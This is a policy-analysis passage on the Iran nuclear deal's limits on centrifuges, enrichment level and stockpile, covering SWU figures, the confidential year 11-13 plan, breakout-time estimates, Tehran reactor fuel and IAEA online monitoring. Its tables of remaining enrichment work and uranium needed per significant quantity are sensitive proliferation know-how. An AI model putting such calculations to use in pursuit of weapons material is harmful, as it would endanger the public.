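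The negotiators also used different figures. *How to Make Sure Iran's One-Year Nuclear Breakout Time Does Not Shrink* (Heinonen and Henderson, 2015) reports that the United States used 0.9 to 1.0 SWU in its breakout estimates while Iran used 0.66. In August 2014 Salehi, Iran's atomic energy chief, had said that nominal output was over 3 SWU and practical output less than 2. Heinonen and Henderson assumed that he was measuring in kilograms of UF6. Most analysts measure in kilograms of uranium, and according to Iran Watch's *Iran's Centrifuges*, the UF6 figure is 1.47 times as high. Converted to uranium, his figures come to just over 2 SWU nominal and about 1.3 in practice. The nominal figure is close to the theoretical values above, which suggests that Heinonen and Henderson's assumption was correct.

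The table below applies each figure to the 5,060 machines. The last column shows how many IR-1s Iran could have run if the deal had instead capped capacity at 5,000 SWU a year, as Heinonen and Henderson wanted.

| Figure used for one IR-1 | SWU a year | Capacity of 5,060 machines | Machines under a 5,000 SWU cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iran's figure in the talks | 0.66 | 3,300 | 7,600 |
| Natanz average, summer 2011 | 0.74 | 3,700 | 6,800 |
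| US estimate, low end | 0.9 | 4,600 | 5,600 |
| US estimate, high end | 1.0 | 5,100 | 5,000 |
| Salehi's practical figure, converted | 1.3 | 6,600 | 3,800 |
| Theoretical maximum | 2.2 | 11,100 | 2,300 |

The Brookings commentary concluded that 1 SWU was a reasonable assumption, which fits the record better than 1.3 because no average for Natanz in Albright and Walrond's data exceeded 1 SWU. Heinonen and Henderson concluded from the 1.3 figure that breakout time might be seven or eight months instead of a year, but 1.3 is an upper bound because Salehi had said "less than 2". The commentary also pointed out that Iran had wanted a large uranium stock to bargain with and had little reason to hold its machines back.

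### Why the deal counted machines

Because estimates varied this much, the parties would have had to agree on a figure for each machine before they could set a SWU cap. If they had accepted Iran's figure of 0.66 SWU, Iran could have installed 7,600 centrifuges, and better maintenance might have raised their output to 1 SWU each, about 50% more than the cap allowed. Inspectors also cannot observe separative work directly. They have to infer it from weeks or months of feed and product, by which time a violation would be well under way, and an operator can keep the result low by running the machines badly.

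Installed machines are much easier to check. An inspector can walk along a cascade and count them, and the IAEA had published such counts for years before the deal. A count also includes idle machines, which made up about half of Iran's total before the deal. Idle machines add nothing to current output but would add a lot in a breakout.

But a count is useful only if the machines are alike. According to Goldston, a cascade of 175 IR-6s, Iran's main advanced model in recent years, can produce 912 SWU a year, or about 5.2 per machine. If Iran had filled its 5,060 places with IR-6s, it would have had a capacity of about 26,000 SWU a year instead of 5,000. The deal prevented this by naming the model, and its main text, which USIP reproduces, let Iran replace failed centrifuges only with others of the same type.

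Iran might still have built a better machine and called it an IR-1. On 14 January 2016, two days before the deal took effect, the Joint Commission adopted a template that describes each model by nine features, mainly the dimensions of the rotor and casing, the materials, and the expected output. Iran had to give the values to the IAEA and the Joint Commission, but the public version omits them. The advanced models had tolerances of 2 to 10 percent on their main dimensions. The IR-1 had none, because Iran had settled its design long before. Iran needed the Joint Commission's approval for any departure from the template.

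The template does not list rotor speed, and it could not stop Iran from running its existing machines better. *Uranium* had expected a measurement procedure under which a significant improvement in the IR-1 would break the cap. But the procedure that the Joint Commission adopted credits each IR-1 with 1.0 SWU a year "based on historic experience" and schedules tests only for other models. The remaining gap was probably small. To beat its credited output, an IR-1 would have had to do better than Iran had managed in years of trying, and even at 1.3 SWU per machine the total would have risen by less than a third.

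### The change to SWU after year 10

A count of IR-1s could not last beyond the first ten years, because Iran was then to start replacing them with IR-2m and IR-4 centrifuges. It set out how in a long-term plan that the parties kept confidential. The Institute for Science and International Security saw a copy and quoted much of it. Iran would begin year 11 with the capacity of 5,060 IR-1s at roughly 1 SWU each, and would install between 2,500 and 3,500 of the newer machines by the end of year 13. The exact number depended on the measured output of one machine:

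- at 3.6 SWU a year or less, Iran could install 3,500;
- at 5 SWU or more, it could install 2,500;
- between the two, the number fell in inverse proportion to output.

Both ends of the range give about the same capacity, since 3,500 × 3.6 is 12,600 SWU and 2,500 × 5 is 12,500. The IR-2m and IR-4 had achieved about 3.7 and 3.8 SWU in cascades, which would allow about 3,300 to 3,400 machines. Any IR-1s still running would reduce the allowance by an equivalent amount. The limit was now in effect about 12,500 SWU, which the parties would convert back into a number of machines that inspectors could count.

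The conversion needed a measurement that both sides would accept. The Joint Commission's paper, EEAS's *Procedure to determine the SWU attribution to the IR-1, IR-2m and IR-4* (2016), lays it out:

1. In the six months before year 10, Iran runs a test on a small IR-4 cascade and keeps the results to itself, apparently as a rehearsal.
2. Early in year 11, once Iran has installed a full cascade of the new machines, the formal measurements begin. They set the number of further cascades, and Iran and the IAEA repeat them every eight months until the end of year 13.
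3. Iran declares the normal settings of its cascades, such as rotor speed, temperature and gas flow. The layout of the cascade has to be the one it uses for production.
4. The IAEA picks a cascade at random. Iran feeds it natural uranium gas at a constant rate for nine hours, so that it settles, and then collects all the product and tails for three hours in containers that both sides know to be empty.
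5. Iran and the IAEA weigh the product and tails. Iran mixes each sample thoroughly and analyses half of it, and the IAEA analyses the other half in its own laboratory.
6. They do this at the declared flow and at flows 15 percent above and below it, and then repeat the whole set on the same cascade. Only the average of the two results at the declared flow counts.
7. Iran reports the averaged result to the Joint Commission, and the IAEA confirms whether Iran's weights and concentrations agree with its own. If they differ and the two cannot resolve it, the Joint Commission takes over.

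The calculation applies the usual formula for separative work to the measured masses and concentrations, scales the result from three hours to a year, and divides it by the number of centrifuges in the cascade.

In three hours, a cascade of 164 IR-2ms achieving 3.7 SWU per machine a year would produce only about 57 grams of uranium enriched to 3.5 percent and a little over 500 grams of tails at 0.4 percent. Scaling these amounts up to a year multiplies any error in weighing or analysis by 2,920, which is a good reason to use separate laboratories and take a second set of measurements.

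Iran would have had a reason to make its centrifuges look weak. If a test measured 3.6 SWU a year for centrifuges capable of 4.5, Iran could have installed 3,500 of them and had 15,750 SWU a year, a quarter more than intended. The random choice of cascade and the production layout would have made this harder. The tests at higher and lower flow presumably would have too, because an underfed cascade should improve when it gets more gas. The plan adjusted the number of machines if the measured output changed from one test to the next, so Iran would have had to repeat the deception every eight months or lose part of its allowance.

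Above 5 SWU, Iran had the opposite incentive. The number of machines stayed at 2,500 however productive they became, so at 6 SWU each Iran would have had 15,000 SWU within its plan. The Institute for Science and International Security thought Iran might reach 6 SWU by raising rotor speeds, which would be difficult but achievable. Iran abandoned the limits before the formal measurements were due, so nobody found out whether the procedure would have worked.

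## Limits on testing and building advanced centrifuges

The cap on IR-1s could limit Iran's enrichment capacity only as long as Iran did not replace them with better centrifuges. Based on the output the Institute for Science and International Security expected from each model in a full cascade, Iran could have matched the 5,060 IR-1s at Natanz with about 1,350 IR-2ms, 770 IR-6s or 385 IR-8s.

The IR-8 figure is the least certain, because Iran had not yet enriched uranium in an IR-8 when the institute made its estimate in 2016. The institute took a theoretical output of 16.2 SWU from an official and assumed that a cascade would achieve 80 percent of it, or about 13 SWU. Salehi had spoken of 24 SWU. If he was again measuring in kilograms of UF6, that converts to about 16.2 SWU, so he was probably quoting the theoretical maximum.

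Advanced centrifuges would also make cheating easier because Iran would need fewer of them. JINSA's *Iran's Short Breakout Time Under JCPOA 2.0* (2022), from a Washington think tank that opposed the deal, argues that Iran could reinstall advanced centrifuges faster than the IR-1s needed for the same capacity. David Albright, president of the Institute for Science and International Security, told the US Senate in *Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA)* (2015) that small secret plants using highly advanced centrifuges could escape detection for months.

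The negotiators limited the testing and manufacture of advanced centrifuges, as well as the machines in use, because Iran could otherwise have spent ten years perfecting replacements. Knowledge is also harder to take back than equipment. CSIS's *Iran's Evolving Nuclear Program and Implications for U.S. Policy*, written after Iran had begun to exceed the limits, says that Iran could remove centrifuges and dilute uranium, but that what it had learned might make long breakout times impossible. In Iran Watch's *President Obama's NPR Interview on the Iran Nuclear Framework* (2015), Obama named advanced centrifuges as one of the most contentious subjects in the talks.

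### Testing model by model

Annex I, which the EEAS publishes, names eight centrifuge models, and Iran agreed not to build or test any others. For ten years it could run only four of the advanced models with uranium. It could also do mechanical tests, which normally involve no uranium, on up to two single machines of each advanced model. The table combines these rules with Iran's long-term plan and the institute's output figures.

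| Model | SWU a year in a full cascade | Tests with uranium, years 1 to 10 | Planned for years 11 to 13 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IR-2m | 3.7 | None | 2,500 to 3,500 machines in production, together with the IR-4 |
| IR-4 | 3.8 | One single machine and one cascade of up to 10 | As for the IR-2m |
| IR-5 | No figure | One single machine | Nothing specified |
| IR-6 | 6.5 (estimate) | Single machines, then cascades of about 10 and about 20; up to 30 after eight and a half years | Up to 30, then one cascade of up to 150 from the middle of year 12 |
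| IR-8 | 13 (estimate) | One machine, then 3, about 10 and about 20; up to 30 after eight and a half years | Up to 30, then one cascade of up to 84 from the middle of year 12 |
| IR-6s, IR-7 | No figure | None | Nothing specified |

The limit on cascade size was probably the most restrictive of these. Centrifuges perform worse in a full cascade than alone or in small groups, so Iran could not know how well a new model worked until it had run a full cascade of them. It had already run the IR-2m and IR-4 in cascades of 164 machines each at the Natanz pilot plant, and the deal required it to dismantle both cascades. A month before the deal, Heinonen and Henderson calculated that the cascades at the pilot plant, including some IR-1s, could do 1,300 to 1,700 SWU a year. They thought Iran's breakout time would have fallen to about eight months if it had kept them.

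The long-term plan also set the pace of testing. Iran was to spend a year on mechanical tests of the IR-8, then test it with uranium in four steps of roughly equal length. Each step would have lasted nearly two years, since seven and a half years remained before the limit rose to 30 machines. Iran could design new models on computers, including at universities, but it needed the Joint Commission's approval to build a prototype for mechanical testing. It also agreed not to work on other enrichment methods, such as lasers, for ten years.

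Testing a centrifuge with uranium enriches some of it. At the estimated outputs, 30 IR-6s and 30 IR-8s in the pilot plant would have done nearly 600 SWU a year, more than a tenth of the main plant's capacity. Iran therefore had to do its research without accumulating enriched uranium. Welded pipes in the IR-6 and IR-8 cascades recombined the enriched and depleted streams into natural uranium, and the IAEA had to verify that operators could not draw off either stream. Iran could still measure the enriched gas before the streams met, so it learned how well the machines worked without gaining material. Iran could have cut the welds, but inspectors could enter the pilot plant every day.

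### Building centrifuges without rotors

Iran could start making IR-6s and IR-8s in larger numbers at the end of year 8, up to 200 of each a year, but without rotors until the end of year 10. After that it could build complete machines at the same rate and store them above ground at Natanz, under continuous IAEA monitoring.

Annex I does not explain the rotor rule, but the rule may have been meant to protect the one-year breakout time, which was still supposed to hold while Iran was making the machines. In two years Iran could have made 400 machines of each model. With rotors, the stored machines would have had a capacity of about 7,800 SWU a year, one and a half times that of the 5,060 IR-1s. Without rotors they could not enrich anything, and Iran would have had to make 800 rotors on equipment that the IAEA was monitoring before it could install the machines.

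Iran also benefited, because it could open and test its factories before year 10. The Bipartisan Policy Center's *Iran Deal* called the result an effective "surge capacity" for when the first limits ended. The rule allowed Iran to make only as many centrifuges as were "consistent" with its plan, but nobody had defined "consistent." In 2016 the Institute for Science and International Security reported that Iran already seemed to want more spare parts than its broken machines justified.

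### The confidential plan for years 11 to 13

Annex I refers to a plan for the years after the cap on IR-1s, which Iran would write and submit to the IAEA. Iran had negotiated the plan's contents with the six powers, which approved them. The Belfer Center's guide, *Uranium*, had already reported the outline, in which newer machines would replace all the working IR-1s.

In July 2016 the Associated Press obtained the document from a diplomat and published the numbers in a story that CBS News carried. The AP reported that Iran could install the new machines from January 2027 and then enrich at more than twice its existing rate. That date looks a year late, because year 11 began in January 2026, counting from Implementation Day in January 2016.

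The State Department replied that there was "no secret document or secret deal", and a US official said that Iran's submissions to the IAEA were confidential. Members of Congress had been able to see the plan. *Iran Requests IAEA Review Security* (Davenport 2016) reports that Iran asked the IAEA to review how it protected such information, and that the agency denied leaking it. The Institute for Science and International Security argued, it seems rightly, that the plan should never have been secret because it was no more sensitive than the published parts of the deal. The secrecy also left outsiders to guess about the most disputed years of the agreement, and some guessed badly.

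The plan's legal status was also weak. Iran called it a voluntary commitment, though Annex I required the country to follow it and the IAEA was to confirm Iran's compliance each year. The institute worried that Iran might speed up the schedule unilaterally, leaving the other parties without a clear remedy.

The plan stopped at the end of year 13, after which Iran could install as many IR-2ms and IR-4s as it could build. The limit of 200 a year each for the IR-6 and IR-8 apparently still applied until the end of year 15. Iranian officials were talking about a capacity of 100,000 SWU a year. In the Foundation for Defense of Democracies' *Iran's Breakout Time Drops Below Administration Benchmarks*, Heinonen calculated that this would take 20,000 to 25,000 IR-2ms or 7,000 to 10,000 IR-8s. At 200 a year, even 7,000 IR-8s would have taken 35 years, so until year 16 Iran would have had to rely on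 the older models.

### From twelve months to four

The institute used the plan to estimate Iran's breakout time at the end of year 13. It started with 12,500 SWU a year from the IR-2ms and IR-4s, then added the two test cascades:

12,500 + (150 × 6.5) + (84 × 13) = 14,567 SWU a year

Iran's enrichment capacity under the cap was 4,500 to 5,060 SWU a year, so it would have roughly tripled. The US government estimated the breakout time under the cap at twelve months or more, and tripling capacity would have cut twelve months to about four.

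The institute assumed that:

- Iran would start with 300 kg of low-enriched UF6 and no usable uranium near 20 percent;
- it would not reinstall any centrifuges from storage;
- the new machines would work as well as expected;
- breakout time would fall in exact proportion as capacity rose.

In August 2015 the same institute had estimated a breakout time of six months, based on discussions with US and EU officials. That corresponds to a doubling of capacity, but the plan allowed more than that. Even without the IR-6 and IR-8 cascades, the method gives just under five months.

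The institute called the new figure preliminary and accepted that simple scaling might underestimate the breakout time. Reconnecting the cascades, for example, takes about as long however productive they are. But if this takes two weeks, allowing for it adds only about ten days. Dividing the 5,400 SWU needed for one significant quantity by a capacity of 14,567 SWU a year gives 4.4 months, which also supports the estimate. The performance of the machines was a bigger uncertainty, since the IR-4 had not worked well and the IR-8 might not have worked at all. On the other hand, a breakout using stored centrifuges would have been faster.

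Some critics published much shorter estimates of breakout time. The Bipartisan Policy Center's *Can Iran Gain Nuclear Weapons Capability While Complying with the Deal?*, written without access to the plan, put it at about ten weeks from year 13 and under three weeks by year 16. It counted each year's production of IR-6s and IR-8s as equivalent to 4,400 more IR-1s, and the ten-week figure seems to assume that Iran would install all of these centrifuges by year 13. The plan allowed only one full cascade of each type, so four months is the better estimate for that year. Heinonen's estimate of "a few weeks or less" fits a plant of 100,000 SWU, which would need about 20 days starting from natural uranium, but not the capacity planned for year 13.

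### The argument over limits that expire

Critics objected that the deal only postponed the problem. Obama had strengthened their case in April 2015, when he told NPR that in years 13 to 15 breakout times "would have shrunk almost down to zero". A State Department spokeswoman said he had been describing a world without a deal, according to The Times of Israel's *Washington walks back 'near-zero' Iran breakout time comment*. Her explanation is hard to reconcile with the transcript, where Obama adds that the United States would by then know much more about Iran's programme. Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, was still citing the remark in July, as Michigan Public's *Obama* (2015) reports. When NPR asked Obama again in August, he said that after 15 years breakout time would return to roughly where it was, "a matter of months".

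Obama argued that the deal gave the United States more than a decade in which it would have a year to respond to a breakout, and that Iran's government or its interests might change in that time. If they did not, he said, a future president would still have every option that he had, and better information. Albright, whose institute took no position on whether to support the deal, doubted that the options would last. He pointed to the 1994 Agreed Framework between the United States and North Korea. Ten years after signing it, North Korea had renounced it and was building nuclear weapons, and the United States had lost its earlier leverage. This precedent shows that a president who waits may end up with fewer options, though it cannot show that Iran would have done the same as North Korea.

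Defenders also replied that many limits would outlast the cap on centrifuges. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Fact Sheet* (2015) lists 15-year limits on the stockpile, enrichment level and enrichment sites, and monitoring lasting 20 or 25 years. Iran's obligations under the Non-Proliferation Treaty were permanent. The State Department argued that breakout time would fall gradually after year 10, largely because the stockpile limit would last until year 15.

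The arithmetic supports the State Department for those years. With the capacity planned for year 13, Iran would have needed 4.4 months to make one significant quantity from natural uranium, but only about five weeks if it had already held enough low-enriched uranium. The stockpile limit therefore added about three months. Once the limit expired, Iran would have needed a little over four months at the same capacity to build up the roughly 1,800 kg of low-enriched gas that the Bipartisan Policy Center considered sufficient for one bomb.

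The longer-lasting monitoring would have made secret plants harder to build, but it would not have slowed an open breakout at Natanz. Inspectors can report a breakout, but other governments need time to respond. The Bipartisan Policy Center put the minimum time needed at about a month, because the deal's dispute process took 30 days. Albright thought that after year 15 breakout time could shrink to days, and that Iran might produce enough material for one or two bombs before inspectors noticed.

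The two sides were partly comparing the deal with different alternatives. Albright wanted the United States to declare in advance that it would oppose any large Iranian enrichment programme, even after the limits ended, and the deal fell short of that goal because it allowed such a programme from year 16. *Uranium* includes differing estimates of breakout time by year 15, some of two to three months and others of a few weeks. But it also considers what Iran could do without an agreement. Iran could install more and better centrifuges straight away, and perhaps reach a breakout time of weeks or days much sooner.

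## The 3.67 percent ceiling and the removal of 20 percent uranium

The deal barred Iran from enriching uranium above 3.67 percent for 15 years. The negotiators limited the enrichment level separately from the stockpile because the same weight of uranium can be a small part of what one bomb needs or enough for several, depending on its enrichment. At 3.67 percent, the 203 kg of uranium allowed under the stockpile cap is about a quarter of what one significant quantity requires. At 20 percent it would have been enough for one and a half significant quantities, and at 60 percent for nearly five.

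### Work completed at each level

Producing one kilogram of 90 percent enriched uranium from natural uranium takes about 193 SWU, with tails of 0.3 percent. The share of that work already done on a stock of enriched uranium is the total minus the work still needed to bring it to 90 percent. The calculation below assumes that the later stages leave natural uranium (0.711 percent) as their tails. Operators can feed these tails back in at the start, so none of the earlier work is wasted.

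For uranium at 3.67 percent, the mass balance gives the feed for 1 kg at 90 percent:

(0.90 − 0.00711) / (0.0367 − 0.00711) = 30.18 kg, of which 29.18 kg becomes tails

The value function is 1.758 for the product, 4.869 for the tails and 3.028 for the feed, so the remaining work is:

1.76 + 142.05 − 91.36 = 52.4 SWU

That is 27 percent of 193, so 73 percent of the work is complete. The same method gives the other rows. The last two columns are for one significant quantity, which is 27.8 kg of uranium enriched to 90 percent.

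| Enrichment level | Share of work completed | SWU still needed | Uranium needed at this level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.711 percent (natural) | 0 | 5,400 | 6,100 kg |
| 3.67 percent | 73 percent | 1,460 | 840 kg |
| 4.5 percent | 76 percent | 1,280 | 650 kg |
| 5 percent | 78 percent | 1,200 | 580 kg |
| 20 percent | 92 percent | 430 | 130 kg |
| 60 percent | 98 percent | 110 | 42 kg |
| 90 percent | 100 percent | 0 | 28 kg |

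The assumption about tails matters most at low enrichment levels. If the operator stripped the tails to 0.3 percent throughout, the share at 3.67 percent would fall to 64 percent, but the shares at 20 and 60 percent would still be about 90 and 98 percent.

Henderson (2018), in *Technical Implications of Trump's JCPOA Announcement*, explains the pattern by counting atoms. Natural uranium has 993 atoms of U-238 for every 7 of U-235. At 3.5 percent enrichment there are 193 for every 7, at 20 percent there are 28, and at about 90 percent there is only one. By 20 percent, the plant has removed 965 of the 992 U-238 atoms it must remove to reach about 90 percent. The count slightly exaggerates the progress, because the last atoms each take more work to remove than the first. But it shows why the early stages account for most of the work, since they process tonnes of gas while the final stages handle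 a few dozen kilograms.

Real cascades need more material than the formulas predict. The table implies that about 190 kg of UF6 at 20 percent is enough for one bomb, but Davenport and colleagues estimated 240 to 250 kg for Iran in 2013. Enrichment plants also tend to work in steps. Albright and Burkhard, in *Iranian Breakout Estimates and Enriched Uranium Stocks*, describe a four-step route that Pakistan developed and passed on to Iran, from natural uranium to 3.5 percent, then 20, 60 and 90. A state with enough 20 percent uranium has only the last two steps left. They also estimated that starting from 4.5 percent instead of 3.5 percent could cut breakout time by 15 to 20 percent, and the method used for the table gives about 15 percent.

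### Why 3.67 percent and why 15 years

Power reactors use fuel enriched to about 3.67 percent. Richard Nephew, a sanctions and non-proliferation expert quoted in the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *The State Of The Deal* (2019), called the limit "a convenient figure" and said that the exact number mattered less than keeping the level low. Iran could comply without changing how it ran its cascades, since the IAEA had measured the product of the main Natanz plant at 3.47 percent in late 2009. The redesigned Arak reactor was also to use fuel enriched to no more than 3.67 percent.

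A somewhat lower ceiling would have gained little, since enriching uranium to only 2 percent already takes about 61 percent of the work needed to reach weapons grade. Only a ban on enrichment would have removed this head start altogether. The Arms Control Association's *Zero Enrichment*, written when the Trump administration was demanding such a ban, argues that the demand would make a deal impossible and that tight limits with monitoring could work. Iran had refused to stop enriching through years of sanctions, so in practice the negotiators could choose only among low ceilings.

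One reactor, the Tehran Research Reactor, needed uranium enriched above 3.67 percent. It makes medical isotopes and runs on fuel at 19.75 percent. Under Annex I, as the EEAS publishes it, Iran would buy this fuel abroad. If no supplier agreed to a contract, the other parties would send the uranium as oxide, in batches of about 5 kg. They would send each new batch only after the IAEA had confirmed that Iran had mixed the last one with aluminium for fuel or made it into targets for isotope production. Each batch would contain about a thirtieth of the uranium needed for one significant quantity at that enrichment level.

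Annex I does not explain why the ceiling lasts five years longer than the centrifuge cap, but Iran's planned expansion provides a reason. By the end of year 13, Iran could have had a capacity of about 14,600 SWU a year. If it had also been free to keep its 300 kg of gas at 20 percent, it would have needed only 430 SWU to finish one significant quantity, or about 11 days of enrichment, plus the time to rearrange its cascades. With the ceiling and the stockpile cap still in force, the estimated time for that year was about four months. The longer term was probably also easier for Iran to accept, because its power reactor needed nothing above the ceiling, whereas the centrifuge cap delayed the large plant its leaders wanted.

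A second clause, also for 15 years, barred Iran from producing, seeking or acquiring uranium enriched to 20 percent or more. While the 3.67 percent ceiling was in force, it already barred Iran's own plants from producing such uranium, but the second clause also barred Iran from buying it abroad.

### Fuel for the Tehran reactor

The United States agreed in 1967 to supply the Tehran reactor, which at first ran on uranium enriched to 93 percent. After India used civilian nuclear assistance to build its first nuclear explosive in 1974, Washington began encouraging countries to convert such reactors to fuel less useful for weapons. An Argentine institute converted the Tehran reactor, which by 1993 was running on Argentine fuel enriched to 19.75 percent, just under the 20 percent threshold for highly enriched uranium.

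In June 2009, with a year to eighteen months of fuel left, Iran asked the IAEA to help it find a new supplier. The Belfer Center's *The Deal That Got Away*, co-written by US delegation leader Daniel Poneman, describes the negotiations that followed. American and Russian officials proposed that Iran send about 1,200 kg of its low-enriched uranium, roughly three-quarters of its stock, to Russia. Russia would enrich it further and France would make it into fuel, giving Iran about 120 kg of uranium enriched to 19.75 percent, enough to run the reactor for 10 to 15 years. Iran accepted the proposal in principle in Geneva on 1 October, and its negotiators provisionally agreed on terms in Vienna later that month. Tehran then backed away, while President Mahmoud Ahmadinejad faced mass protests over his disputed re-election.

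Gary Samore, the White House arms control coordinator, thought Iran's request had been "basically a ruse to justify higher enrichment levels". The collapse of the swap is consistent with that view, but it could also have failed because Iran's divided government could not agree to send most of its uranium abroad. Iran did have a reactor that was running out of fuel, and few countries could supply more.

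On 7 February 2010, Ahmadinejad announced that Iran would make the fuel itself. The next day the IAEA received a revised description of the Natanz pilot plant that provided for enrichment up to 20 percent. On 9 February the IAEA asked Iran to wait until the agency had adjusted its safeguards. Iran started that evening, and inspectors who arrived on the 10th found the cascade already running. By the 11th, according to Iran's own measurements, enrichment had reached 19.8 percent. Iran used a single cascade of 164 first-generation centrifuges, according to Iran Watch's *Iran Begins Production of 20 Percent Enriched Uranium* (2010).

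### Why the stock alarmed negotiators

The quantities soon looked too large for one small reactor. Salehi, Iran's atomic energy chief, said the cascade could make 3 to 5 kg a month and the reactor needed 1.5 kg, according to AFP's *Iran atom chief declares start of higher uranium enrichment* (2010). By 2013, after production had spread to Fordow, Iran was making about 15 kg of gas a month, roughly seven to ten times the stated need, depending on whether Salehi's figure was for uranium or gas. Iran had also moved about 1,950 kg of low-enriched gas to the pilot plant, more than one cascade could have used in a year. Arms Control Today's *Iran Raising Uranium-Enrichment Level* put that amount at more than 90 percent of everything Iran had produced since 2007.

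American officials worried mainly about the 20 percent uranium in gas form, which Iran could feed back into its centrifuges and enrich to 90 percent. To do the same with finished fuel, Iran would first have had to take the fuel apart, separate and purify the uranium, and turn it back into gas while inspectors watched the reactor.

The new stock also complicated any later swap. When Washington considered a revised offer, Iran already had about 30 kg of 20 percent gas, which the Federation of American Scientists' *New Fuel Deal with Iran* counted as equivalent to 200 kg of low-enriched gas.

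### Dilution, oxide, fuel plates and export

When the interim agreement took effect in January 2014, Iran had 209.1 kg of uranium gas enriched to up to 20 percent. By 14 April it had diluted 104.56 kg to 5 percent or less, the IAEA reported. It later diluted another 3.84 kg of residue from storage cylinders. It fed 100 kg into a process that turns the gas into uranium oxide powder. The remaining 0.7 kg went to the IAEA as samples and reference material, according to *Iran's Near 20 Percent Stock* (Albright and Izewicz, 2014), which accounts for the whole amount.

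Dilution lowered the uranium's enrichment, but conversion to oxide changed only its chemical form. Albright and Izewicz calculated that Iran's oxide, if converted back to gas, would still be enough for one weapon, and that reconversion would take months. They wanted Iran to reduce the oxide stock below 100 kg. To guard against reconversion, the interim agreement banned Iran from building a line for it, and the IAEA confirmed that the fuel plant had none. Iran still had about 230 kg of the oxide at the time of the final deal, according to a chapter of the Belfer Center's guide, *The Iran Nuclear Deal*.

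The final deal allowed Iran to make the oxide into fuel plates for the Tehran reactor, sell it abroad or dilute it to 3.67 percent or less. Iran could also sell abroad or dilute to that level any scrap that could not go into plates. It agreed that for 15 years it would not build or run any plant for converting plates or scrap back into gas.

Work on the plates sped up as sanctions relief approached. Iran used 57.4 kg of oxide for the reactor's fuel between July 2014 and the end of June 2015, according to the IAEA's *Status of Iran's Nuclear Programme* (2015). By January 2016 the total was 119.8 kg, plus 5.75 kg in small plates for making a medical isotope, according to the agency's final tally in the UN Security Council's *Note by the President of the Security Council* (2016). Iran also recovered 44.7 kg of usable uranium from scrap and put 41 kg of it into fuel.

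The rest left the country on 28 December 2015, when a ship sailed for Russia with more than 11 tonnes of low-enriched material. According to *Secretary of State Kerry's Update on Progress Toward Implementation Day of JCPOA* (Kerry, 2015), the ship carried all of Iran's 20 percent uranium that was not already in fuel plates. Iran received natural uranium in exchange.

The plates stayed in Iran, but by then they were much harder to misuse. According to a footnote in the IAEA's *Verification and Monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2016), Iran had irradiated all of them in the reactor, which makes fuel highly radioactive and difficult to handle. The Institute for Science and International Security took this to suggest that Iran had no unirradiated 20 percent uranium left. It called that better than expected, though it wanted confirmation.

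### Checking the level

Inspectors have long checked enrichment levels by taking gas samples and wiping plant surfaces for stray uranium particles. Both methods are precise but slow. Gas results could take three weeks or more, mostly because the samples had to travel from Iran to the IAEA's laboratories in Austria. Particle results also need careful interpretation. Swipes taken at Natanz up to late 2009 included some particles at 4.4 percent, although the plant's product averaged 3.47 percent. That was consistent with Iran's declared limit of 5 percent, and even under a 3.67 percent ceiling, a single particle at 4.4 percent would not have proved a violation.

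For the deal, the IAEA installed a device at Natanz called the On-Line Enrichment Monitor. It fits around a pipe that carries gas from the cascades and works in three steps:

1. A detector counts gamma rays of a particular energy that U-235 emits. The count rises with the enrichment level and with the amount of gas in the pipe.
2. Sensors measure the gas's pressure and temperature, from which a small computer calculates its density.
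3. The computer uses the density to correct the count for the amount of gas, which leaves the enrichment level.

At constant pressure and temperature, a move from 3.67 to 20 percent would multiply the monitor's count by about five and a half, so operators could hardly hide it. The monitor runs continuously, encrypts its data and can work on battery power, and the IAEA seals its boxes and coats them in a paint that shows tampering. The US National Nuclear Security Administration's *OLEM* (2016) says the technology began as a way to monitor the dilution of highly enriched uranium under a US-Russian agreement. *Enrichment Measurement with the On-Line Enrichment Monitor (OLEM)* explains that the device can also measure the gas entering a cascade hall and the tails coming out. Inspectors could combine these measurements with weights or flow rates to check whether any U-235 had gone missing.

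The main technical weakness is that uranium builds up on the inside of the pipes and gives off the same gamma rays as the gas. Analysts can estimate this contribution and subtract it, but this takes time and makes the result less certain. According to the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory's *Next-Generation Monitor Combats Nuclear Threats* (2026), the US laboratory has built a prototype that measures the gas and the deposits separately. The IAEA kept taking some samples at Natanz for precision.

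The enrichment monitors cover only the pipes they are fitted to, and they depend on the host country's consent. Iran later had monitoring equipment removed, then let the IAEA install enrichment monitors on the lines producing 60 percent enriched uranium, according to BE Digest's *Monitoring Equipment Returns to Only Some Iranian Sites*.

### Easy to verify, quick to reverse

The ceiling was easier to police than the cap on centrifuges. It applied to every centrifuge model, so there was no need to agree on how productive each one was, and instruments could measure the enrichment level without relying on Iran's records. But Iran could abandon the limit without building anything. In 2010 it went from about 3.5 to 19.8 percent within two days of starting. On 7 July 2019 it announced that it would exceed 3.67 percent (Gambrell 2019, *AP Explains*), and the next day the IAEA found that it was enriching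 to 4.5 percent. Restoring the limit can also be fairly quick, since Iran diluted half its 20 percent gas in twelve weeks in 2014.

Breaching the ceiling does not by itself put a state close to a bomb. Nephew said Iran's July 2019 breach had "not reduced breakout time at all really", because Iran had not yet accumulated much uranium. The 5,060 IR-1 centrifuges allowed by the deal would need about a year to make 130 kg of 20 percent uranium from natural uranium. Other governments would therefore have had months to react to an early breach if Iran had kept to the permitted capacity, but far less time once it had more centrifuges or a larger stock of low-enriched uranium.

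## The 300 kilogram stockpile cap and its exemptions

The deal limited the quantity of enriched uranium as well as the enrichment level, because uranium at 3.67 percent has already had nearly three-quarters of the work needed to make it weapons-grade. Annex I required Iran for 15 years to keep its total enriched uranium stockpile at or below 300 kg of uranium hexafluoride (UF6) enriched to up to 3.67 percent, "or the equivalent in different chemical forms". Iran exceeded the limit in July 2019.

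Iran could dispose of any excess by diluting it to the natural level or by selling it abroad in return for natural uranium. Either way, Iran kept material to feed into its centrifuges but lost the enrichment already done. Annex I also let Iran try to sell the excess to a fuel bank that the IAEA was setting up in Kazakhstan.

In practice the cap also limited production. Filling it takes about 790 SWU at 0.4 percent tails, which the 5,060 permitted IR-1s could supply in about two months. After that Iran had to sell or dilute the excess, or slow down. It seems to have slowed down, since the Institute for Science and International Security's *Analysis of the IAEA’s Fifth Iran Nuclear Deal Report* (2017) mentions that Iran was not enriching much uranium at its main plant.

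### Converting between chemical forms

Uranium weighs the same whatever it is combined with, so the parties could compare gas, powder and fuel by the weight of the uranium alone. A molecule of UF6 contains one uranium atom, with an average atomic weight of 237.9 at this enrichment, and six fluorine atoms of 19 each. The uranium in 300 kg of gas is therefore:

300 × 237.9 / (237.9 + 6 × 19) = 202.8 kg

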